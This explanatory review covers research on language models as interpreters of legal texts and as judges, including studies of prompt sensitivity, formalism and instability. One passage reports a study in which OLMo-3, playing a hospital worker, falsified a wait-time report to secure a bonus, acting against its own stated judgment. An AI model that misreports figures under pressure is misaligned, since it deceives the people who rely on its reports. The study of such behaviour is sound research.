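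Johannes Kruse later used GPT-4o to simulate the 2,835 participants, each with a realistic demographic profile, and got an even closer match (p = 0.915), but he used the same test, which has the same weakness here. As with Jaeger's lawsuits, both models may have been trained on the published results, and the prompts that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to guess even gave the number of participants. A better test would use words that no survey has covered and collect the models' answers before surveying people.

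When Engel and McAdams told the model they were asking because of a ban on vehicles in the park, it became somewhat less likely to call things vehicles, though the change could be due to chance (p = 0.075). They tried other rules as well, including one against driving a vehicle under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and found that the model's answers depended much more on the object than on the rule. Some effect of context is desirable, because a judge needs to know what "vehicle" means in the rule, not just in general.

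### Reading contracts

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Arbel and Hoffman make the best-known argument for using models to interpret contracts. They took well-known contract cases, found the actual agreements, and asked models what the disputed terms meant. Their first example comes from Hurricane Katrina, when water broke through the levees of New Orleans. Insurance policies excluded damage from "floods", and the parties disagreed about whether that included floods with a human cause. A model can take the rest of the contract into account, whereas a dictionary gives the same definition of "flood" for every policy. A review on the legal website Jotwell emphasises this advantage.

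Arbel and Hoffman concluded that models were good enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. But their evidence was a handful of case studies on early models, and a court's decision does not show what ordinary people thought a contract meant. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that no experiment can show whether a model's interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Their objection is weaker for ordinary meaning, where researchers can at least compare the model's answers with people's survey responses.

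In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) answer the objection with a different experiment. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked lay people, experienced lawyers and models to predict what the parties had agreed. Lay people were right about half the time, twice as often as expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time, and models 88%. Even where the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time.

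This is strong evidence that models can work out what the parties to a commercial contract agreed, but not that they read contracts as lay people do. The models did well because they read the terms differently from lay people. A model that read exactly like a lay person would have got about half the terms right.

### One question, two answers

A model that reports ordinary meaning should give the same answer when somebody rewords the question without changing its meaning. Suppose John, a contractor, has insurance for his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline behind a family's house, their daughter is hurt on it, and the family sues him and wins. The insurer wants to know whether ordinary speakers would call this landscaping. Purushothama and colleagues use this story to illustrate nine ways of asking whether John is covered. Here are two of them, with the answers of an imaginary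 model that tends to agree with whatever it reads.

| Question | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the statement "John is covered by the insurance"? | Yes | Covered |
| Do you agree with the statement "John is not covered by the insurance"? | Yes | Not covered |

John wins with one question and loses with the other, although the facts and the policy are the same. Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 real models on 138 insurance stories, with all nine wordings. For the assistant version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, switching between the two questions used in John's case changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

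Only nine of the 2,070 story-model combinations produced the same verdict with every wording. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because some wordings caused far more disagreement than others. When asked whether they disagreed that the person was covered, models contradicted their own majority verdict 61% of the time, compared with only 9% for the plain yes-or-no question. One wording contained a double negative that people also find hard. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave a unanimous verdict on only five of the 138 stories, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of them.

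In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested how much models' answers change when a question is reworded. He took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rephrasings of each, compared with the 20 that Arbel and Hoffman had used. He concluded that the answers depend heavily on the wording, the choice of model and how the researcher turns the model's output into a verdict. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of his rephrasings changed the wording considerably, so not every change in the answer is a mistake.

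Arbel and Hoffman used Choi's published figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict in five disputes would flip when the question was rephrased. The estimate was at most 3% of rephrasings in two disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and roughly 30% to 50% in the other two, which is close to tossing a coin. They reply that all five disputes come from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts. But judges are most likely to want help with such cases, since there is little reason to ask a model about a word whose meaning everyone agrees on.

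Some of the instability may come from the scoring. Researchers often look at the probability that the model gives to "yes" or "no" as its first word, rather than reading a written answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how researchers measure sensitivity to prompts, found that such methods account for much of the apparent sensitivity on other tasks. Choi used two scoring methods, and Arbel and Hoffman calculate that for one dispute, one method implies a flip rate of at least 28% and the other a rate of at most 3.5%. Purushothama and colleagues also relied on first-word probabilities, though they checked a sample of written answers by hand and found their method more reliable. The exact flip rates are therefore uncertain, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain a change of 46 points between two questions scored the same way.

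### Where a model's answer comes from

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a word ordinarily means, as one American judge has done. They reject two assumptions that people who trust the answers tend to make, that the training text is a fair sample of everyday language and that the model can summarise it accurately. They also show that changes to a question so small that the judge might not notice making them can produce opposite answers.

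A model answers a question about "landscaping" by predicting a suitable reply, not by searching its training text for gardeners who use the word and counting what they mean by it. Purushothama and colleagues think that such replies draw mainly on what people say about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, and less on how people use them. The results from GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this explanation. When it had to define "vehicle" first, it gave dictionary-like definitions about transporting people or goods, and its answers moved further from those in the survey.

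The same problem can hide regional meanings. In parts of the American South, a toboggan is a knitted cap. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that when a judge asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it mentioned only the sled. That answer might be right for most of the country but wrong for a contract between two shops in Tennessee.

In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, critics make a similar objection to the vehicle experiment. They say the percentages that Engel and McAdams report measure the chance that GPT would say yes, not how people use the word. This is correct, but a model's answers could still be useful if they reliably matched what people say, and we can check that without knowing how the model produces them.

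### How close are the models to people?

Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with about 1,300 American speakers of English, who had judged the same insurance stories in an earlier study by Waldon and others. About 30 people judged each story. When asked a plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models each gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 stories, and three of those six gave the same answer for all 138. In 84 stories, most people thought the customer was covered. Individual models found the customer covered in anywhere from 0 to 138 stories.

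GPT-4 came closest to people's answers. How strongly it leaned towards "covered" explained 60% of the variation in how many people said so. With the best cut-off between its two verdicts, GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83% of the stories, compared with 61% for guessing "covered" every time. The researchers could choose that cut-off only because they knew what people had said.

Eric Martínez got a similar result in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), using questions from real American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of them, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez found this encouraging because the courts did no better at matching lay people. Purushothama and colleagues think an error in about one case out of six is too many, especially when there is no reliable way to tell from the model's output which case it is. Both can be right, since a model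 may be no worse than a judge's guess and still be a poor replacement for a survey.

The researchers' prompt may partly explain one of GPT-4's clearest errors. In the test case, Belinda has insurance against "escape of water", which the policy defines as a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her. The prompt told the model to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house surely is one. People may have focused instead on the fact that paint is not water.

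### More prompts, more models or more dictionaries?

Defenders of models suggest asking a question many times in different words and averaging the answers. This helps with some problems. If a model tends to answer yes, a researcher can ask both whether John is covered and whether he is not covered, and the two errors will partly cancel out. A majority vote over nine wordings would have made GPT-4's verdicts fairly stable. But averaging cannot remove an error that appears in every wording, such as a tendency to call too many things vehicles. In the vehicle experiment, averaging would have combined one useful prompt with three misleading ones.

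Variation in a model's answers across prompts also does not measure disagreement among people. If 40 out of 100 rephrasings of a question produce the answer that a bicycle is not a vehicle, that shows how unsure the model is, not that 40% of the public would agree.

Using several models can reveal when one is unusual. Arbel and Hoffman found that models from different companies agreed with each other more than people did when predicting missing contract terms. However, models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman report that GPT-4.1 differed from the average human answer by 19.7 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9, while a typical person differed from it by 21 to 23.

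Arbel and Hoffman take this as a defence, because the models are about as close to the crowd as one person is. That comparison is fair for a judge who would otherwise rely on personal intuition. But a cheap survey would easily beat either model, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. The average of 25 random people would typically miss by only 4 or 5 points.

It is useful to check a model's answer against other sources if they are independent. Dictionaries are not independent sources, because models are trained on them. Dictionary definitions can also be too broad. *Merriam-Webster* defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which would seem to include a baby carrier, but only 8% of people in Tobia's survey called a baby carrier a vehicle.

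Databases of real usage provide better evidence of how people use words. Lee and Mouritsen proposed using them in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), with the park rule as one of their examples. A researcher can search millions of sentences to see what "vehicle" refers to. But Tobia found that this method finds typical examples, such as cars, and misses less typical objects that people still count as vehicles. People rarely call a bicycle "the vehicle" in conversation, yet two-thirds say that it is one. A later study by Justin Sytsma found that usage data matched survey answers more closely than Tobia had thought. A judge who gets different answers from a model, a usage database and a dictionary learns that the word is difficult, but not which source best reflects how ordinary speakers understand it.

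### Are newer models better?

Purushothama and colleagues tested mostly small models with little post-training, chosen to test the common claim among supporters that enormous amounts of training text are enough to reveal ordinary meaning. The results are strong evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence about the models people use in 2026.

Petersen and others (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5, using new human answers to similar insurance stories. Purushothama and colleagues report that the model's answers were fairly steady across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but did not match people's answers well. Better models may therefore largely solve the problem of sensitivity to wording without closing the gap with ordinary speakers.

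More reasoning might widen that gap. On a set of clauses from employment contracts, GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more reasoning effort made performance worse. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* attributes these results to models treating ambiguous terms too critically. The benchmark was a legal classification task, so it does not show what lay people would have said. But searching every clause for ambiguities is how a cautious lawyer reads, and most people do not read their insurance policies that way.

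## Do models apply legal rules more strictly than judges when they decide a case?

Posner and Saran gave models the role of judge in two cases that federal judges had decided in experiments. The strongest models nearly always chose the outcome that the law seemed to require, while the judges often did not. But it is debatable whether the judges were wrong. Models have also been much less consistent in cases that the law does not settle.

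### What formalists and realists disagree about

In 1949 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a case about explorers trapped in a cave. To avoid starving, they throw dice to choose one of the group, then kill and eat him. After their rescue they stand trial for murder. Two of Fuller's five fictional judges apply the murder statute as written and convict, which makes them formalists. The other three also consider morality or the practical effects of a conviction, as realists expect judges to do. Two of them acquit, and one cannot decide.

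Realists claim that considerations like these influence judges even when their opinions cite only law, and many think this influence is sometimes good. An experimenter can test whether the influence exists by changing a legally irrelevant detail and seeing whether the decisions change, but the result can't show whether judges ought to ignore that detail.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The main question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

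The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier decision in which the tribunal had held that specific direction was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction. The others read one in which the tribunal had held that it was necessary, which favored reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither precedent was binding, but law professors the researchers surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

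In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024), the same researchers gave the case to 91 students from elite American law schools. Posner and Saran then gave each version of the case to GPT-4o 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the figures in *Judge AI*.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
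|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction far more often than Horvat's. The gap was 45 percentage points in the original article and 37 in the data Posner and Saran used, which correct three votes. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, whose votes moved slightly against it. The students and GPT-4o, by contrast, responded to the precedent but hardly at all to the defendant.

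The difference between GPT-4o and the judges comes mostly from the top row, where four judges out of ten upheld the conviction and GPT-4o did so every time. In the other rows, which have only six to eight judges each, they were at most 16 points apart. However, a larger study supports the finding that judges pay little attention to precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, a review of such experiments, Holste and Spamann (2023) call the effect of law on judges "puzzlingly weak".

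GPT-4o was also less formalist than the students. When the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail and its training text would reflect that.

Some later models were much stricter. Across the four versions, Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 percentage points, depending on the randomness setting, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ by 58. But Llama 4 Scout was easier on the sympathetic defendant, as was GPT-4.1 at one setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about the defendant because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents, but this is doubtful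 because the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

None of the judges, students or GPT-4o runs cited sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its opinions and the judges in 61%, so anyone who read only the opinions would have thought the judges were formalists, like GPT-4o.

### Six attempts to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

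Posner and Saran tried six other prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In the first, they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. GPT-4o answered 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant made much difference to its forecast. Later models may be better forecasters. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) found that GPT-5 and three other models predicted some aspects of the Supreme Court's decisions surprisingly well, though the usual measures exaggerated their success.

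Next, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Its opinions mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse for his crimes. Its average distance from the judges shrank from 21 points to 18, but only because the model stopped following precedent.

They also had it read Fuller's story and predict how each of the five fictional judges would decide Horvat's appeal, in which a precedent favoured upholding his conviction. It sensibly predicted that the two formalists would uphold the conviction and that two of the others would reverse it. But when they told it to decide the appeal as a realist, it upheld the conviction and used policy arguments to defend the precedent, even though it could describe how a realist might depart from the law.

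The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers only when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. They report that this prompt made the model more like a human judge, but they also write that the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did. Asking the model to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment changed little.

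Six prompts failed on one 2024 model, but another prompt might work. The judges' pattern is also a poor target for a model, because there were so few judges in each version that their percentages partly reflect chance.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

American judges rarely hear appeals about war crimes, so Posner and Saran turned to a more ordinary case. It came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get all of it under Nebraska law, but the Kansas law in the experiment capped such damages at $250,000.

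The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The accident happened in one of these states, and Parker and Rodgers both lived in the other. The court was in either Wyoming, whose rule applies the law of the place of the accident, or South Dakota, whose standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived. Details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic. Varying the court, the accident's location and the more sympathetic party produced eight versions.

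In one version, the court is in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, both people lived in Kansas, and Parker is the sympathetic one. By the researchers' reading, the judge should apply Kansas law and award $250,000. Only two of 11 judges did so, while GPT-5 did so in all 25 runs. Sympathy for Parker doesn't seem to explain the other nine judges' decisions, because Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy across all eight versions. Even when Rodgers was the sympathetic one and everything else stayed the same, only four of 12 judges applied the cap that would have helped him.

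The table gives the share of decisions that followed the law as Klerman and Spamann defined it. The figures for models come from Posner and Saran.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Models that behave very differently can all score near 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, because it always chose the state where both people lived. A model that always chose Nebraska to avoid the cap would also score 50%, and one that chose at random would score about the same.

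GPT-5 probably did not get its perfect score by memorising the study. When Posner and Saran showed it the case materials and asked where they came from, it could not identify the source and sometimes wrongly attributed them to the law professor Cass Sunstein. It also scored 100% when they told it that it was in an experiment. Still, the result comes from a single model making 200 decisions in the same dispute.

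### Were the judges avoiding the cap?

The judges applied the cap in nine of the 28 cases (32%) where the law seemed to require it, and in ten of the 33 (30%) where it did not. The legally correct answer therefore made almost no difference to whether Parker lost two-thirds of her damages.

Posner and Saran suggest that many judges disliked the cap itself. A judge may feel no sympathy for Parker and still think that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation. Judges have shown similar views in real cases, with fourteen state supreme courts striking down caps on such damages. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. In a 2021 draft of their article, Klerman and Spamann also noted that many judges unexpectedly awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

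But dislike of the cap explains at most part of the result, because ten of the 29 decisions that departed from the law imposed the cap on Parker. The other 19 spared her from it. Posner and Saran acknowledge that the sample is too small to establish the effect.

Many judges were confused about where people lived. Rodgers had moved to South Dakota after the accident, but the standard depends on where both people lived when it happened. In 14 of the 26 departures under that standard, the judge reasoned that the two lived in different states. Nine of these judges avoided the cap and five imposed it, so the mistake did not always help Parker. A judge who wanted to compensate her might have accepted the mistake more readily, but the written reasoning would not distinguish this from an honest misreading.

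GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 departures from the law, all of which avoided the cap. In seven of the 21, it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice in those versions mentioned this in writing. Both Llama models also tended to avoid the cap, unlike GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran think some models may have learned from their training text that caps are unfair.

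### What counts as an error?

Posner and Saran call any departure from the law, as the original researchers defined it, an "error", but they doubt that the word always fits. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. An official comment adds that if both parties share a home state, that state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, but it does not require judges to apply that state's law in every case.

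One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and Parker's long hospital treatment were all in Kansas. The judge thought these links outweighed the fact that both people had lived in Nebraska. Posner and Saran are not sure this was wrong. If the standard allows either answer, GPT-5 followed the law no better than that judge. It either used its discretion the same way every time or applied the standard as if it allowed only one answer.

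The remaining 13 judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which is much clearer. Ten of them (77%) followed it, while GPT-5 followed it in all 100 runs. Two of the other three judges used a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap. This gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures of 52% and 100%, and it depends on only three judges.

Even a clear departure from the law may be part of good judging. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and realists argue that judges prevent absurd or unjust results by bending a rule when necessary. Posner and Saran take the students' results as a sign that strict rule-following is not what makes judges good. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

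The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because students lack experience of clients, trials and the effects of judgments, and would make worse judges for that reason even if their respect for precedent were a strength. Posner and Saran themselves discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered how serious the crime was. A program that predicted the risk of flight could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. Posner and Saran reply that few legal questions depend on a single prediction like this.

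The two experiments also involve different kinds of departure from legal rules. A judge could publicly defend full compensation for a disfigured accident victim, and some state supreme courts have done so. It is harder to defend upholding a conviction because the defendant was rude about the tribunal, when the appeal is about what the prosecution had to prove. A model may lose something of value by ignoring the victim's disfigurement, but it probably loses nothing by ignoring the defendant's rudeness.

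### The same case, twenty times

Anyone who applies the law strictly should at least decide the same case the same way each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts. One judge had dissented in each case, so the law did not clearly favour either side. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and each party's best arguments in five paragraphs, changing the names and giving no hint of who had won.

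The researchers gave each summary to three models 20 times, in the same words and with the randomness setting at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its answers about who should win were not all the same.

| Model | Unstable on | Agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% of questions | 52.9% of the time |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14, though its randomness setting could not be lowered to zero. Even with that setting at zero, small differences in how a company's servers order and round their calculations can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

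A question counts as unstable even if a model gives 19 answers for one side and only one for the other. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many questions with roughly that split. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound legal analysis in them. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. The models were unstable even though each question included an instruction to think step by step.

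Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance, and Gemini 1.5 less often. They give a margin of error of about one point, but they count the 20 answers to each question as separate evidence. With only 500 different questions, the real margin is closer to four points, so none of the models clearly differs from chance. The models agreed with one another much more often, 70% to 79% of the time. The models may have learned similar habits, or the summaries may have accidentally favoured one side.

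These results are consistent with GPT-5's perfect record in the car accident case, which had a built-in answer and came with the full text of every authority the parties cited. The split appeals had already divided experienced judges, and o1 had instructions to make both sides' arguments equally strong. The models used on those appeals were also older than GPT-5. GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal were not fully repeatable either. When Posner and Saran reran all 100 with settings meant to reproduce them, only 76 came out the same.

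We can't easily tell whether human judges would be more consistent, because nobody can give a judge the same case 20 times and have the judge forget it each time. But judges may not decide cases at random. Virginia's Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull from office after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Posner said in his lecture that when a case is close enough for a coin toss, he would rather have a human toss the coin, "so we can argue about it".

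### Better arguments and real cases

Judges should also change their minds for the right reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked models to decide constitutional questions and found their answers highly sensitive to the prompt and to counterarguments. Some sensitivity is desirable, since a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result. But a judge who always agrees with the more skilled lawyer isn't deciding the case on its merits.

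In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how easily advocacy sways models acting as judges. They had stronger and weaker models write arguments for each side of 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and other models decided the cases. If a verdict changes when a stronger advocate takes over one side, while the facts and the law stay the same, the judge is responding to the advocacy. Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the arguments, which should make no difference to a fair judge. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments varied how well the parties argued, so a model could follow the law perfectly in both and still be easy for a good advocate to mislead.

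Deciding a case can also require writing a full ruling, as well as choosing between two outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which included writing a ruling. The best ruling, by GPT-4.1, scored 37 out of 100. The examiners found missing formalities, misplaced reasoning and citations of nonexistent provisions. Posner and Saran asked only for a decision and a paragraph of reasons, and found GPT-5's paragraphs clear and accurate in every run.

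Posner and Saran are now studying real cases in *Artificial Appellate Courts*. Real cases would show whether the pattern extends beyond the two invented cases, but they are harder to score. The published opinion may have been in the model's training data, researchers cannot change one fact at a time, and the court's decision is not always legally correct.

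## Why does the answer change with the task, the prompt and the model?

Models playing ordinary people give custom more weight than cost, as jurors do, while the strongest models playing judges almost always apply the law. These results are compatible. One model could do well on both tests, because Arbel looked for directional agreement on a standard, while Posner and Saran marked each answer in the car accident case right or wrong.

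No single model has yet clearly followed the law in one set of experiments and judged like lay people in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model tested in both. It usually followed the law in the accident case, but when it played personas, it was among the exceptions to the lay pattern in all three of Arbel's experiments. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from testing different models.

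### Does supplying the law make a model stricter?

Posner and Saran gave their models the full text of the authorities the parties cited in the accident case, while Arbel's vignettes contained little or no law. Models can use law that a prompt supplies. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tested six small models on 150 multiple-choice questions about the law of Bangladesh. Adding five sections of a statute, including the one that settled the question, raised the accuracy of five of the models by 14.7 to 19.3 percentage points. Without the deciding section, their accuracy fell by 8.0 to 15.3 points, so they were using that section, not just picking up the topic from the surrounding text.

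GPT-5 also seems to have relied on the law in its case file, which described a Kansas cap on damages that no longer exists. When Posner and Saran included the file, GPT-5 answered every time that Kansas has a cap. It may have followed the file despite having learned in training that the law had changed, or it may not have retained that information. When they gave it the opening of the decision that struck down the cap, it could not continue the text.

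But stating a rule is not enough to make a model rigid. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people and four models whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guest with a quiet guide dog breaks the words of the rule but respects its purpose, while a guest with a squawking parrot does the opposite. Both the words and the purpose affected how the people and every model rated the cases. One of the models, GPT-4o, had followed precedent in the war crimes appeal and paid little attention to the defendant's character. The two studies are not fully comparable, because lawyers often use a rule's purpose to interpret it, whereas a defendant's rudeness is legally irrelevant.

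Longer files don't seem to make models stricter either. In *Judge AI*, the defendant's character had no detectable effect on models that read summaries of the longest documents, but it had a detectable effect in four of the eight tests in which the model read everything. The two groups used different models, so the length of the file may not explain the difference.

### Judge, citizen or nobody in particular

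The role in the prompt can change a model's answers. Arbel's personas, for example, reduced the effect of cost. But a model can follow precedent strictly without being asked to act as a judge. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war crimes conviction as a legal scholar, it followed precedent even more closely than it had as a judge.

Models playing jurors look very different. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) put models on simulated juries in controversial criminal cases and had the defendant make an emotional statement. The models stuck to their early impressions, and ideology or a sense of affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. But the prompts gave each juror a profile to act on, and the statements were meant to be moving. A judge given the same profile and statement might have reacted similarly.

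A model's answer can change even when it is told to act as the person in a situation instead of judging what that person should do. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave small models 248 situations in which breaking a moral norm would be useful. In one, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting less than 30 minutes. When asked what Dana should do, a model called OLMo-3 consistently chose to report 38 minutes. When told that it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the situations that passed the study's checks, its actions contradicted its own judgment of what should be done about one time in five.

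The role was only part of the reason for this. As an observer, the model explained its view before choosing, but as Dana it could reply only with a letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes before acting, it broke the norm less often.

### What post-training rewards

A base model is a model that has had no post-training. Comparing it with an assistant built from the same weights (the numbers learned in training) shows what post-training changed. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of behavioural experiments. They measured how much probability each model gave to the answer each person chose.

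Base models almost always did better than assistants trained to follow instructions or to reason. The average gap was small (Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models), but for instruction-following models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. The assistants' more uniform answers didn't fully explain the gap. If legal judgments follow the same pattern, models learned their lay intuitions in the first stage of training, and post-training weakened them.

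Post-training does not have to make models less human. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model given extra training on human answers from such experiments. That training made it better at predicting people's answers, even on tasks it did not include.

Developers' training methods also differ in their effects. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each built an assistant from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Reblitz-Richardson found that Meta's version acted against its own moral judgment under pressure, while Ai2's showed no detectable tendency to do so. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that instruction training made Llama models, and to a lesser extent Qwen models, more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norms.

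*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of base models and their post-trained versions. The base models already organised moral language in ways that matched human labels, and post-training changed parts of that structure. So a model probably learns both lay and legal ways of judging during pretraining, and post-training makes some of them more prominent. This would explain why models trained on similar text can give such different advice, as they did about breaking contracts.

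The experiment does not settle whether strict judging comes from the training text or from a safeguard that developers added, the two explanations Posner and Saran offer. *Judge AI* warns that its conclusion about training text may not apply to models trained with human feedback, but the assistants it tested had already gone through post-training. Testing a base model could separate the two explanations. If the base model completed the case file as strictly as the assistants did, the training text would be enough to explain the strictness.

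### Reasoning and newer models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the car accident case, the five models that Posner and Saran class as reasoning models followed the law 89% of the time on average, while the other three did so 63% of the time. But GPT-4o, which does not reason first, followed the law more often than o4-mini, which does. The classification is also uncertain, because Posner and Saran list Llama 4 Scout as a reasoning model in one article but not in the other.

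Varying the reasoning within one model is more informative. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes moved models towards the stated rule. In some situations, a written rule required approval before acting, but waiting would harm an absent third party. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards waiting. In Meta's Llama, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its usual size, and the model moved towards contacting the person who could approve.

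Nunes and colleagues got a different result when they increased the reasoning effort of several models. Most applied rules just as before, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat more weight to the rule's purpose, which made them less literal. GPT-oss models therefore moved in opposite directions in the two studies. One possible reason is that Reblitz-Richardson's situations, unlike the guide dog story, give the model an incentive to break a rule, and reasoning helps it follow the rule anyway.

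In the accident case, reasoning may simply have prevented mistakes such as GPT-4o's frequent confusion about where the two people lived, which rereading the file would catch.

Posner and Saran see newer models becoming steadily more formalist. The two newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had perfect scores, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed the law much less often than GPT-4o, which came out about a year before them. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, reasoning and post-training, so release date alone explains little. Nunes and colleagues tested the newest model in these studies, Claude Sonnet 5, only on simple rules. The trend may not continue in the models of late 2026.

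### When the subject of an experiment is a model

A model may have been trained on the study that an experimenter is trying to repeat, so Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories after the models' training data ended. The models still judged much as people did. People unexpectedly relied about 10% less on the words of the rule in the new stories than in the old ones. All four models also relied on them less, a change they could not have copied from the published results.

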